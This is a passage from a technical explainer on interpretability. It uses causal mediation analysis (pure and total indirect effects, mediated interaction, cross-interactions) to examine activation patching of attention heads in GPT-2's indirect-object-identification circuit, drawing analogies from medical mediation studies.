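For a network, the mediated interaction (INT) doesn't require binary variables. Subtracting the denoising effect from the noising effect gives

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{TIE}-\mathrm{PIE} &= [\,Y(a)-Y(a,M(a'))\,]-[\,Y(a',M(a))-Y(a')\,]\\ &= Y(a)-Y(a',M(a))-Y(a,M(a'))+Y(a') = \mathrm{INT}\end{aligned}$$

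It follows that TIE = PIE + INT. Since TE = PDE + TIE, we also have TE = PIE + PDE + INT. The result of a noising experiment therefore always includes the interaction.

The same four outcomes also make a different pair of differences:

$$\mathrm{INT} = [\,Y(a)-Y(a',M(a))\,]-[\,Y(a,M(a'))-Y(a')\,]$$

Now each bracket is the effect of switching the bypass from corrupted to clean, with the component clean in the left bracket and corrupted in the right one. For L9H9, INT is −2.281, so restoring either the head or its bypass adds 2.281 less to the logit difference when the other is already clean than when it is corrupted. The interaction is a joint property of the head and its bypass, and it can't be attributed to either one from the arithmetic alone.

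### OR circuits and AND circuits

Two toy circuits show the extremes of this interaction. In both, the component and its bypass each carry a 1 on the clean prompt and a 0 on the corrupted prompt. The OR circuit outputs 1 if either carries a 1, and the AND circuit outputs 1 only if both do.

| | OR circuit | AND circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run, Y(a) | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted run, Y(a') | 0 | 0 |
| Denoising, Y(a', M(a)) | 1 | 0 |
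| Noising, Y(a, M(a')) | 1 | 0 |
| PIE | 1 | 0 |
| TIE | 0 | 1 |
| PDE | 1 | 0 |
| INT | −1 | 1 |

The component is sufficient but not necessary for the output in the OR circuit, because the bypass can also produce it, and necessary but not sufficient in the AND circuit. Pearl's example of a patient who recovers only with both the drug and the aspirin has the structure of an AND circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda used circuits of this kind to explain why noising and denoising can give different results. Noising components one at a time misses both halves of an OR circuit, and denoising them one at a time misses both halves of an AND circuit.

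A network can behave like this without logic gates. Suppose the component and the bypass each add 0 or 1 to a single number z, and the later layers compute the output from z. If the output equals z up to a ceiling of 1, this is the OR circuit, since the second 1 has no effect. If the output stays at 0 until z reaches 1 and then rises, this is the AND circuit. When both changes push z in the same direction, the interaction is negative if the curve of output against z flattens and positive if it steepens.

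### Which prompt is the baseline

The values in the table depend on which prompt the researcher labels as clean. Marking the effects after an exchange of labels with a star,

$$\mathrm{PIE}^{*} = Y(a,M(a'))-Y(a) = -\mathrm{TIE}, \qquad \mathrm{TIE}^{*} = Y(a')-Y(a',M(a)) = -\mathrm{PIE}$$

The network and all four runs are the same, but the run that gave the total indirect effect now gives the pure indirect effect, with the sign reversed. INT is unchanged, because −PIE − (−TIE) = TIE − PIE.

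A researcher who exchanges the prompts would often reverse the outcome too, for example by scoring "John" minus "Mary" instead of "Mary" minus "John". The minus signs then cancel, so PIE and TIE trade places and INT changes sign. In this sense, an OR circuit for one behaviour is an AND circuit for the opposite behaviour, just as "not (A or B)" means "not A and not B".

In a drug trial, going without the drug is usually the natural baseline. IOI with three-name corruptions has a similar asymmetry, since only the clean prompt repeats a name. But if one prompt has a singular subject and the other a plural subject, either could serve as the baseline. This affects how to interpret the PIE. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe it as the effect that flows exclusively through the component, and the TIE as that effect plus an interaction. Their algebra is correct, but one could equally well describe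 the PIE as the TIE minus an interaction. The PIE is "pure" in the sense that the bypass is in its baseline state, though the bypass can still affect the result.

### Interaction as curvature

How large can the interaction be? A component adds its output to the residual stream, and everything that happens afterwards is a function of the stream's new value z. Let Ψ be that function, so that Y = Ψ(z). It includes all the later layers as well as the outcome metric. Let z' be the value of the stream in the ordinary corrupted run, δ_M the change in the component's output from the corrupted to the clean prompt, and δ_B the corresponding change in the bypass. The four outcomes are then

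$$\begin{aligned} Y(a') &= \Psi(z') & Y(a',M(a)) &= \Psi(z'+\delta_M)\\ Y(a,M(a')) &= \Psi(z'+\delta_B) & Y(a) &= \Psi(z'+\delta_M+\delta_B)\end{aligned}$$

These four values of the stream are the corners of a parallelogram. Moving by δ_M changes the output by the PIE if the starting point is z', and by the TIE if the starting point is z' + δ_B. The two can differ only if the slope of Ψ in the direction δ_M changes somewhere between the two sides. Second derivatives measure changes in slope, and the Hessian is the matrix that contains all the second derivatives of a function. By integrating over the parallelogram, Vaidyanathan and colleagues obtain

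$$\mathrm{INT} = \delta_M^{\top}\,\bar H\,\delta_B, \qquad |\mathrm{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max_z \|\nabla^2\Psi(z)\|$$

where H̄ is the Hessian averaged over the parallelogram. The double bars give the length of a vector or, for the Hessian, the strongest curvature in any direction.

As a one-dimensional example, let Ψ(z) = z²/2, whose second derivative is 1 everywhere, with z' = 0, δ_M = 3 and δ_B = 2. The four outcomes are Ψ(0) = 0, Ψ(3) = 4.5, Ψ(2) = 2 and Ψ(5) = 12.5. The PIE is 4.5 − 0 = 4.5 and the TIE is 12.5 − 2 = 10.5, so INT is 10.5 − 4.5 = 6, which matches the formula's 3 × 1 × 2.

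The formula requires Ψ to have continuous second derivatives, and the paper shows that the standard operations in models like GPT-2 and Llama satisfy this. INT is zero if either the component or the bypass has the same value on both prompts. It is also zero if Ψ is additive on the parallelogram, meaning that its output is the sum of one term that depends only on how far the component has moved and another that depends only on how far the bypass has moved. Linear functions are a special case. Either condition is sufficient even if Ψ has sharp corners.

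When the patched activation in each of six IOI heads was moved gradually from its clean to its corrupted value, the size of the interaction (INT) increased roughly in proportion to the distance. The interaction was negative for L9H9 and positive for the S-Inhibition head L8H6.

The bound is useful mainly for predicting where interaction will be large, which is where the two prompts put the network in very different states and the later layers respond nonlinearly. It also shows what first-order approximations to patching leave out, since they use only the slope at one point. It isn't much use for measuring interaction, because four runs give INT exactly, and finding the strongest curvature over a whole parallelogram would be much harder.

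The outcome metric is part of Ψ, so changing the metric can create or remove interaction. Hilkens and colleagues make the same point about medical studies, which can measure interaction on an additive or a multiplicative scale. Suppose changing a component and changing its bypass each add 1 to a logit difference that starts at 0. Changing both adds 2, so they don't interact on that scale. The ratio of the two probabilities is the exponential of the logit difference, so it rises from 1 to 2.72 after either change alone and to 7.39 after both. On the ratio scale, INT is 7.39 − 2.72 − 2.72 + 1 = 2.95.

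### How much the two rankings disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched every attention head in both directions in several GPT-2 models and models from the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They ranked the heads by average PIE and by average TIE, then computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. These are the results for GPT-2 small.

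| Task | Change from clean to corrupted prompt | Correlation of TIE and PIE ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | The names trade places | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | A gendered cue changes | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | The last two digits of a year become 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI | New names replace the old ones, with no repetition | 0.509 |

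In the Greater-Than task, the model has to complete sentences like "The siege lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Agreement was even lower in some larger models, at 0.15 for IOI with new names in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for Greater-Than in GPT-2 XL.

They attribute the pattern to how similar the two prompts are in meaning. The two IOI rows support this best, because they differ only in the corruption and share the same model and task. The explanation fits less well across tasks, since Greater-Than prompts differ in just two digits, yet the rankings agree about as poorly as they do when every name in an IOI prompt is new. The curvature formula depends on how far the activations move and how nonlinear the later layers are, and the number of changed words may be a poor guide to both.

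A rank correlation also gives every head the same weight. Most of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small do almost nothing on these tasks, and their order could change completely without affecting anyone's conclusions. Looking at the heads researchers care about is more informative.

### Which heads each ranking misses

The table shows the effects of ten of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit, averaged over 1,000 prompt pairs with new names. Ranks run from 1 (most positive effect) to 144 (most negative).

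| Head | Class | PIE (rank) | TIE (rank) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name Mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name Mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| L10H10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| L9H0 | Backup Name Mover | 0.076 (12) | −0.024 (128) | −0.100 |
| L9H7 | Backup Name Mover | 0.154 (9) | 0.336 (11) | 0.181 |
| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
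| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate Token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 (5) | 0.544 |
| L4H11 | Previous Token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 (7) | 0.451 |
| L10H7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

L9H9 looks like part of an OR circuit. Its clean output directly raises the logit of "Mary", so restoring that output has this effect even when the rest of the network is processing other names. If L9H9 fails in a clean run, other heads can still produce the answer.

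Restoring L9H6 in a corrupted run helps by 1.085, but corrupting it in a clean run also helps, by 0.473. The toy OR circuit can't produce this pattern because its TIE is never negative. Presumably some later heads either overcompensate when L9H6 is corrupted or suppress the name when L9H6 copies it. The four runs can't distinguish between these explanations.

L8H6 is the most important head in the network by TIE and one of the least important by PIE. Most of this difference comes from the corrupted prompt. L8H6 helps shift the Name Movers' attention away from "John", but the corrupted prompt contains neither "John" nor "Mary", so the restored signal has neither name to act on. The signal and the names are both necessary, as in an AND circuit. The Duplicate Token, Previous Token and Induction heads have the same problem, because they help produce the signal that L8H6 uses.

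In the published values, the top 26 heads by TIE include 19 of the 26 circuit heads, while the top 26 by PIE include 14. Only the PIE list includes L9H6 and three of the Backup Name Movers, and only the TIE list includes L8H6 and eight of the nine Duplicate Token, Previous Token and Induction heads.

Three more heads are missing from both lists: the two Negative Name Movers and L11H2, a Backup Name Mover that lowers the logit difference. They are missing because the ranking takes sign into account, which puts heads with large negative effects at the bottom, and not because of interaction. Ranking by absolute value would include them, along with L9H6, whose TIE is the ninth largest in the network by that measure.

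Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose interpreting combinations of PIE and INT as functional roles. In their scheme, heads with negative INT compensate for one another, heads with positive INT and a PIE near zero depend on context, and heads with negative PIE and positive INT are harmful but partly counteracted by the rest of the model. The scheme matches Wang and colleagues' classes reasonably well, but only five of the eight Backup Name Movers have negative INT, and L11H10, one of the two Negative Name Movers, hardly interacts at all, with an INT of 0.021 against a PIE of −0.849. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the PIE across prompt pairs exceeds the magnitude of its mean, so the average pattern may not hold for a given sentence.

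### Two cases with little interaction

Tracr is a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. Because researchers know how a compiled model works, they use such models to test methods for finding circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined all 129 Tracr programs in the InterpBench benchmark. In 99 of them, the magnitude of INT was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, INT was zero in nearly half of the cases where the patch changed the output.

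This is because the Tracr compiler stores each variable of a program in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. A component and its bypass can therefore interact only where a single operation uses both, for example to compare two counts. Otherwise their effects are additive. A circuit-finding method could score well on most of these programs whether it used noising or denoising, so a good score is weak evidence of how it would handle a head like L8H6.

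The other case is a trained model. Vig and colleagues noticed that the direct and indirect effects in their gender-bias experiments approximately added up to the total effect, which surprised them in such a nonlinear model. Their PIE and PDE can only add up to the total effect if there is no interaction, so they checked for it. They changed "she" to "he" in sentences like "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and compared the probabilities the model gave to two continuations. For every attention head and every sentence, they then compared the indirect effect under one pronoun with the indirect effect under the other. Without any interaction, all the points would lie on a line with slope 1 and intercept 0. The fitted line had a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of 0.00, with an R² of 0.78.

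This result and the rank correlation of 0.603 on the gender-bias task measure different things, so they do not necessarily conflict. Heads with large effects have the most influence on a fitted line, whereas a rank correlation is just as sensitive to the order of heads with very small effects. Vig and colleagues also pooled individual sentences instead of averaging over them, and they patched a head's attention weights rather than its whole output.

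Their outcome was a ratio of probabilities, which can create interaction by itself, but the effects here were too small for that to matter. In GPT-2 small, the pronoun raised the ratio by about 25% on average. If a component and its bypass each raised it by 12%, the combined increase would be 25.4% if the effects multiplied and 24% if they added, an interaction of only 1.4 percentage points.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the finding to the similarity of the prompts, which differ in a single pronoun. That is plausible, though an R² of 0.78 leaves about a fifth of the variation unexplained. Assuming no interaction was a good enough approximation for adding up effects, but it may not be good enough for ranking heads.

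### Removing the interaction or reporting it

Someone who wants a single score for each component may prefer to drop INT. They could rank components by PIE, but this would miss L8H6 and most of the heads that supply its signal, and the result would still depend on the choice of baseline.

Another way to reduce the interaction is to use more similar prompts. Swapping the names in the IOI prompts nearly eliminates INT, and the two rankings almost agree. However, part of the mechanism disappears too, because both rankings leave out all four Induction heads, including L5H5, which has the second-highest TIE when the corrupted prompt has new names. Both prompts now repeat a name, so a head that detects repetition has much less to respond to.

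One could also average the PIE and the TIE, which splits the interaction equally between the component and its bypass. Exchanging the prompts then only reverses the sign of the score. But the average gives components of OR and AND circuits the same score of 0.5, although only the one in the AND circuit is indispensable.

The alternative is to keep INT and report it. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that mediated interaction often corresponds to something a doctor or biologist would recognise. In their simplified example, acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer, but only while the reflux continues, because the inflammation heals if the reflux stops. Their example of pure mediation is a high dose of radiation, which damages the gonads permanently, so infertility can follow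 long after the exposure has ended. The difference matters for treatment, and a single indirect effect would hide it. They also discuss clownfish, which are all born male. One male in a group turns into a female, and she can have offspring only with one of the remaining males, so the group both produces the mediator (the female) and must be present for her to have offspring.

L5H5 is more like the clownfish than the radiation. The head's value from the clean prompt matters only if the rest of the network is processing the clean prompt too. Readers need both the PIE of 0.020 and the TIE of 1.082 to work this out. Reporting both takes only one additional patched run per component and prompt pair, because the ordinary clean and corrupted runs are the same for every component.

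The analogy has limits. All three of Ikram and VanderWeele's examples of mediated interaction are AND-like, meaning the mediator needs the exposure to work, so they offer little help with the Name Movers' negative interactions. INT also treats the whole bypass as a single unit, so it doesn't show which other components a head interacts with. L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, which are Backup Name Movers, have negative INT, which suggests that they duplicate the work of the Name Movers. But their contributions hardly changed when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated all three Name Movers together.

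## Several components that influence one another

To learn which heads duplicate the work of L9H9 and which depend on it, a researcher has to patch more than one head at a time. Medical researchers have a similar problem when a treatment acts through several mediators. They have shown that even with perfect data, there can be many correct ways to divide an effect among the mediators.

### Alcohol, body mass and a liver enzyme

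In *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014) studied how heavy drinking raises blood pressure, using data on 1,275 men from the Russian city of Izhevsk. They considered two mediators, body mass index (BMI) and the liver enzyme GGT. BMI affects GGT but not vice versa, so there are four paths from drinking to blood pressure: through BMI alone, through GGT alone, through BMI and then GGT, and through neither.

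With a single mediator, an indirect effect has two versions, the PIE and the TIE, depending on whether the rest of the system is in its baseline or its treated state. Here there are four paths, and the effect along each depends on the state of the other three, so each effect has eight versions, making 32 effects in all. Choosing one version for each path gives 4,096 possible sums, and only 24 of them equal the total effect. These correspond to the orders in which one could switch the paths from baseline to treated, one at a time. The first path is switched with the other three at baseline, and the last with the other three already treated. If BMI didn't affect GGT, there would be three paths and six orders. Three mediators in a row would give eight paths and 40,320 orders.

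Measuring the effect through each mediator separately is simpler, but these effects needn't add up to the joint effect. One reason is that they can overlap. Suppose drinking adds 1 mmHg through BMI alone, 2 through GGT alone, and 1 through BMI and then GGT. The joint effect is 4, but the effect through BMI is 2 and the effect through GGT is 3, which sum to 5 because both include the shared path. The mediators can also interact. Suppose instead that BMI has no influence on GGT, that a rise in either one would add 3 mmHg by itself, and that a rise in both would add 4. The separate effects now sum to 6. If the mediators are switched one after the other, the first accounts for 3 and the second for 1, so the result for each depends on the order.

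In the Izhevsk data, these choices made little difference, and all 24 decompositions looked similar. Heavy drinking raised systolic blood pressure by an estimated 7.63 mmHg (95% interval 3.89 to 11.37). Estimates for the path through GGT alone ranged from 2.85 to 3.10 mmHg. Gao and colleagues analysed the same mediators in American survey data and estimated the interaction between BMI and GGT at −0.006 mmHg, out of a total effect of 1.93 mmHg.

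For cases with larger interactions, Daniel and colleagues define a summary that averages over all 24 orders (game theorists call this kind of average the Shapley value), but they know of no intuitive interpretation for it. A simpler option is to treat the mediators as one block. Zugna, Popovic and colleagues (2022) did this in *Applied causal inference methods for sequential mediators*, using data on 4,797 Italian infants to estimate the effect of mothers' depression or anxiety in pregnancy on wheezing. The mediators were problems at birth, such as preterm delivery, and later respiratory infections. The joint indirect effect was a 5% increase in wheezing (95% interval −5% to 15%), compared with a direct effect of 57%. A joint effect doesn't depend on the order of the mediators, but it doesn't show how much each one contributes. In a further analysis, they attributed the whole joint effect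 to the infections.

Some of the paths in the alcohol example make BMI a recanting witness, so Daniel and colleagues had to try different values for the correlation between a man's BMI with and without heavy drinking. In a network, a researcher can skip that step by computing a component's value under both inputs, but still has to choose which of the 24 decompositions to report.

### Same layer, successive layers and redundancy

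Two mediators can vary together because the treatment affects both, even if neither affects the other. This is true of attention heads in the same layer, which read the same residual stream but not each other's outputs. In a trial, a researcher who measured only one such mediator could attribute the other's effect to it. Patching avoids this mistake because replacing one head's output leaves the other's unchanged.

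One mediator can also cause another, as BMI affects GGT. Heads in successive layers can form such a chain, because the later head may take the earlier head's output as input. Patching the earlier head then also changes the later one, so their separate effects overlap.

A head can strongly affect a second head that strongly affects the output, and still have no effect on the output. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder.

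Finally, two mediators can interact in their effect on the outcome. Redundant heads do this, because removing one changes the outcome little while the other still works. They can be in the same layer or different layers, so an earlier head may both influence a later one and be redundant with it.

The cross-interaction is the effect of a joint patch minus the sum of the separate effects. The table shows its value in four toy circuits where each head outputs 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. Ablating a head here means noising it, and the numbers are the resulting drops in the output.

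| Toy circuit | First head ablated | Second head ablated | Both ablated | Cross-interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same layer, outputs added together | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Chain: the second head copies the first, and the output copies the second | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Redundant: one head is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Both heads needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

In the chain, cross-interaction arises because ablating the second head overwrites whatever the first head sent. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute cross-interaction to nonlinearities that the patched components share. These can also produce it, but the chain has none. The chain gives the same numbers as the circuit that needs both heads, but a researcher can distinguish the two by checking whether ablating the first head changes the second head's activation.

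Redundancy makes the cross-interaction positive and a single head's mediated interaction (INT) negative, because the two formulas combine the four runs in the same way but with opposite signs.

Confusing these cases can reverse a conclusion. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports on ablations of three features at a time in a biological model. The joint effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects in 94.1% of cases and larger in 0.14%. The paper takes this as evidence that the model is redundant and that it contains no gates that need several features at once. But ablating any one input of such a gate breaks it, so the joint effect is smaller than the sum, as in the last row of the table. If the features were backups for one another, the joint effect would be larger than the sum.

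### The decomposition for any set of components

The theorem of Vaidyanathan and colleagues covers sets of any size. Let Y with the subscript C be the outcome of a clean run in which every component in the set C is ablated, so that the subscript ∅ means an ordinary clean run. Then

$$Y_\varnothing - Y_C = \sum_{M\in C}\mathrm{TIE}(M) + \sum_{T\subseteq C,\ |T|\ge 2}\mathrm{xINT}(T)$$

$$\mathrm{xINT}(T) = -\sum_{R\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|R|}\,Y_R$$

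The first sum adds up the single-component noising effects. The second adds a cross-interaction for every pair, triple and larger group in the set.

The proof is a counting argument. When the second formula is substituted into the first, every run with some but not all of C ablated appears equally often with a plus and with a minus sign, because a non-empty set has as many subsets of even size as of odd size. These runs cancel, leaving only the two on the left-hand side. The theorem therefore holds for any system whose parts can be ablated in every combination, not just transformers. It doesn't explain why a cross-interaction occurs, but it shows how much the single-component scores leave out. A set of 26 heads has 325 pairs and more than 67 million groups of two or more. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), which proposes a method for searching over sets, describes scoring all of these groups as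 infeasible for real models.

For a pair, the formula reduces to four runs:

$$\mathrm{xINT}(A,B) = Y_A + Y_B - Y_{AB} - Y_\varnothing = [\,Y_A - Y_{AB}\,] - [\,Y_\varnothing - Y_B\,]$$

The first bracket is the effect of ablating B when A is already ablated, and the second is the effect of ablating B in the intact model. The cross-interaction is therefore the change in B's TIE when A is ablated. The formula is symmetric in A and B, so the cross-interaction is also the change in A's TIE when B is ablated.

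In the Greater-Than task, for example, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the output of each early MLP with its average over prompts whose starting year ended in 01. They measured the average logit of the valid two-digit endings minus the average logit of the others. Ablating MLP1 alone lowered this difference by 0.374 and ablating MLP2 alone lowered it by 0.517, for a sum of 0.891. Ablating both together lowered it by 1.107, so the cross-interaction is +0.216.

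In their 2023 description of this circuit, Michael Hanna and colleagues presented the early MLPs as a chain in which each depends on the ones before it, except that MLP2 does not depend on MLP1. In a pure chain, every pair would have a negative cross-interaction. Four of the six pairs do, but MLP2 has positive cross-interactions with MLP1 and MLP3, so it seems to partly duplicate their function.

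### Ablating the IOI circuit and the heads outside it

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also ablated large groups of heads in GPT-2 small, using the 1,000 IOI prompt pairs with new names.

| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads of the circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 heads outside it | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Ablating every head does less damage than ablating the circuit alone, and this holds for 860 of the 1,000 pairs. The two groups' separate effects sum to 6.19, so the cross-interaction is 3.68 − 6.19 = −2.51. The published value, −2.52, differs slightly because the figures in the table are rounded.

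The figure for all 144 heads is the total effect of changing the prompt. Both prompts end with the token "to" and MLPs act on each position separately, so once every head has its corrupted output, the computation at the last token is the same as in an ordinary corrupted run. The corrupted prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so its logit difference should average about zero, which puts the clean average near 3.68. Subtracting 4.75 gives about −1.07, so with the circuit ablated and the other heads intact, the model gives "John" the higher logit on average. A likely reason is that "John" occurs twice in the prompt and some of the other heads raise the logits of repeated names. The same 118 heads therefore raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and lower it by about 1.08 when it is ablated.

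Adding up single-head scores would give a poor estimate of these group effects. The TIEs of the four S-Inhibition heads sum to 3.67, and those of the nine Duplicate Token, Previous Token and Induction heads sum to 3.42. Each sum is close to the total effect because both groups lie on the same route, with the nine heads supplying the signal that the S-Inhibition heads use. All 36 pairs between the two groups have negative cross-interactions, as expected for a chain. The 36 interactions sum to −3.49, and the strongest is −0.503, between L8H6 and L5H5.

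This affects how to read faithfulness, the most common measure of whether a circuit explains a behaviour. It compares the full model with a model in which everything outside the circuit is ablated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues write it as

$$F = Y_\varnothing - Y_{\bar C}$$

where C is now the circuit and C̄ is everything outside it. Lower values mean a more faithful circuit. F is therefore a joint noising effect, and for the IOI circuit it is 1.44. The circuit preserves the remaining 2.24 of the total effect, or 61%. But ablating the circuit in an otherwise intact model costs 4.75, which is 129% of the total effect. The gap between 2.24 and 4.75 is the cross-interaction again. A faithfulness score measures what the circuit can do when the other heads are ablated, and it can't reveal how much the circuit contributes when they are working normally.

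F also includes every cross-interaction among the 118 heads outside the circuit. F could be close to zero because those heads don't matter, or because helpful and harmful effects among them cancel. A circuit built from the heads with the highest individual scores needn't be faithful, since the heads left out may matter much more together than separately.

### Self-repair and preemption

Mueller uses a well-known example to distinguish two forms of redundancy, overdetermination and preemption. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit it at the same moment, the breaking is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock hits first, it preempts Billy's, which would have broken the bottle if Suzy had missed. In a network, overdetermination means that two heads both produce the answer in a clean run, while preemption means that the second head produces it only when the first one fails.

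Both forms have the same numbers as the redundant circuit in the table of toy circuits, so ablation scores can't distinguish them. The second head's activation does show the difference, because ablating the first head changes it only under preemption. With a perfect backup, ablating the preempting component alone wouldn't change the output, so Mueller's claim that single ablations would reveal this component but not its backup holds only if the backup is incomplete. Mueller classifies the IOI backup heads as preemption, and in 2024 knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model.

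Mueller's other example of preemption is the Hydra effect. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated single layers of a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts. They compared each attention layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer with how much that logit fell when they ablated the layer. The fall was usually smaller than the direct contribution, although it should be at least as large because later layers also use the layer's output. In one example, ablating layer 18 increased layer 20's contribution. In the middle layers, such responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. This model was trained without dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suspected was the reason models learn backups.

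Preemption explains only part of this response. Late MLPs tend to lower the logit of the top answer, and they lower it less when the attention layers raise it less. When McGrath and colleagues ablated layer 23 of 32, almost the entire response came from these MLPs. The output was partly preserved because the MLPs lowered the logit less, not because another component replaced the layer's contribution.

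Self-repair also occurs on ordinary text when an individual attention head is ablated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head directly contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token, sometimes exceeding the contribution that was removed.

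They also estimate that possibly 30% of self-repair comes from the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Ablating a head often shrinks the stream, so this step scales up whatever remains. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ablation increases the scaling by 2%. The new logit is 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output.

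Components also oppose one another in unpatched models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to partly reverse what the previous layer wrote. The reversal is stronger when the previous layer writes more strongly, so ablating a layer should also remove part of the next layer's reversal, which would look like repair. GPT-2 is one of the two families without this pattern, so the pattern can't explain the IOI backups. However, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) makes a similar argument about IOI itself. It identifies seven heads whose responses to ablation follow the same law, and classifies all seven as counterweights that already oppose other heads in the clean model.

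### Which backup heads respond to losing the Name Movers

A true backup should matter more once the heads it backs up are ablated, so its cross-interaction with them should be positive. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this for the eight Backup Name Movers by ablating all three Name Movers together.

| Head | INT | TIE, model intact | TIE, Name Movers ablated | Cross-interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
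| L11H2 | 0.002 | −0.359 | 0.237 | 0.596 |
| L10H2 | −0.074 | 0.052 | 0.312 | 0.260 |
| L10H6 | −0.132 | 0.177 | 0.274 | 0.097 |
| L11H9 | 0.015 | 0.045 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| L9H7 | 0.181 | 0.336 | 0.364 | 0.028 |
| L10H1 | −0.146 | 0.110 | 0.127 | 0.017 |
| L9H0 | −0.100 | −0.024 | −0.015 | 0.009 |
| L10H10 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 0.098 | −0.015 |

A head's INT doesn't predict its response. L11H2 has an INT of almost zero, yet it responds most strongly, changing from hurting the task to helping it.

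The weak responses of L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 are surprising because these are three of the four backups that most resemble Name Movers. Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads by their direct effect on the logits after knocking out the Name Movers, whereas the TIE also includes effects through later components. A head could therefore write the name more strongly after the knockout while later heads cancel the increase. The two papers also ablated the Name Movers differently, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

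*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) seems to support the original list. It ranks heads by how much their effect grows after the Name Movers are removed. A randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head with probability 0.94, compared with 0.60 when heads are ranked by ordinary single ablations. But this probability depends only on the order of the heads, so a backup can rank highly with a gain as small as L10H1's 0.017 if most of the other heads barely change.

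A positive cross-interaction isn't proof of a backup either. All eight pairs of an S-Inhibition head and a Negative Name Mover have a positive cross-interaction. For example, ablating the S-Inhibition head L8H6 changes the TIE of the Negative Name Mover L10H7 from −1.25 to −0.62, because L10H7's harmful effect depends on L8H6's signal. The two heads form a chain, and their cross-interaction is positive only because the effect that shrinks is harmful.

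An interaction measured between two components may also not hold in a larger group. L10H10's effect grows by 0.050 when L9H9 is the only Name Mover ablated, but not when all three are ablated.

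## What patching one site at a time cannot distinguish

Most patching studies never measure interactions between components, because researchers patch one component at a time. If corrupting a head in a clean run lowers the logit difference by 0.5, researchers usually treat 0.5 as the head's contribution, even when something upstream of the head has changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, ask whether single-site experiments could reveal that the contribution is different in those cases. In general, these experiments can't, because they reach too few of the network's possible internal states.

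### Two heads on a plane

Suppose attention head B reads the output of head A, which is in an earlier layer. We summarise each head's output by one number, a for A and b for B, so any state of the pair is a point on a plane, with a on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical axis. The clean run is the point (a₀, b₀).

A comes before B, so patching B leaves A unchanged and moves the state along the vertical line a = a₀ through the clean point. Patching A moves the state sideways, but B then recomputes its output, so the researcher doesn't choose the state's height. In the simplest case, B's output is a linear function of A's, and the state moves along the sloping line b = ma + c. Patching one site at a time therefore reaches only the states on these two lines, however many replacement values the researcher tries.

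Now take any hypothesis that predicts the network's output at each point of the plane, and add a multiple of

$$(a-a_0)(b-ma-c).$$

The first factor is zero everywhere on the vertical line, and the second is zero everywhere on the sloping line. The new hypothesis therefore predicts the same result as the old one for every single-site patch, so more patches of this kind can't distinguish them. Kadu and colleagues use the term "blind space" for the set of all such differences that an experimental design can't detect.

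For example, suppose the clean point is (0, 0) and B copies A, so m = 1 and c = 0. The blind term is then a(b − a). The two hypotheses are that the output equals a + b and that it equals a + b + a(b − a).

| Experiment | a | b | Output if a + b | Output if a + b + a(b − a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch B to 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Patch A to 2 and let B recompute | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
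| Patch A to 2 and hold B at its clean value | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Patch A to 2 and B to 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

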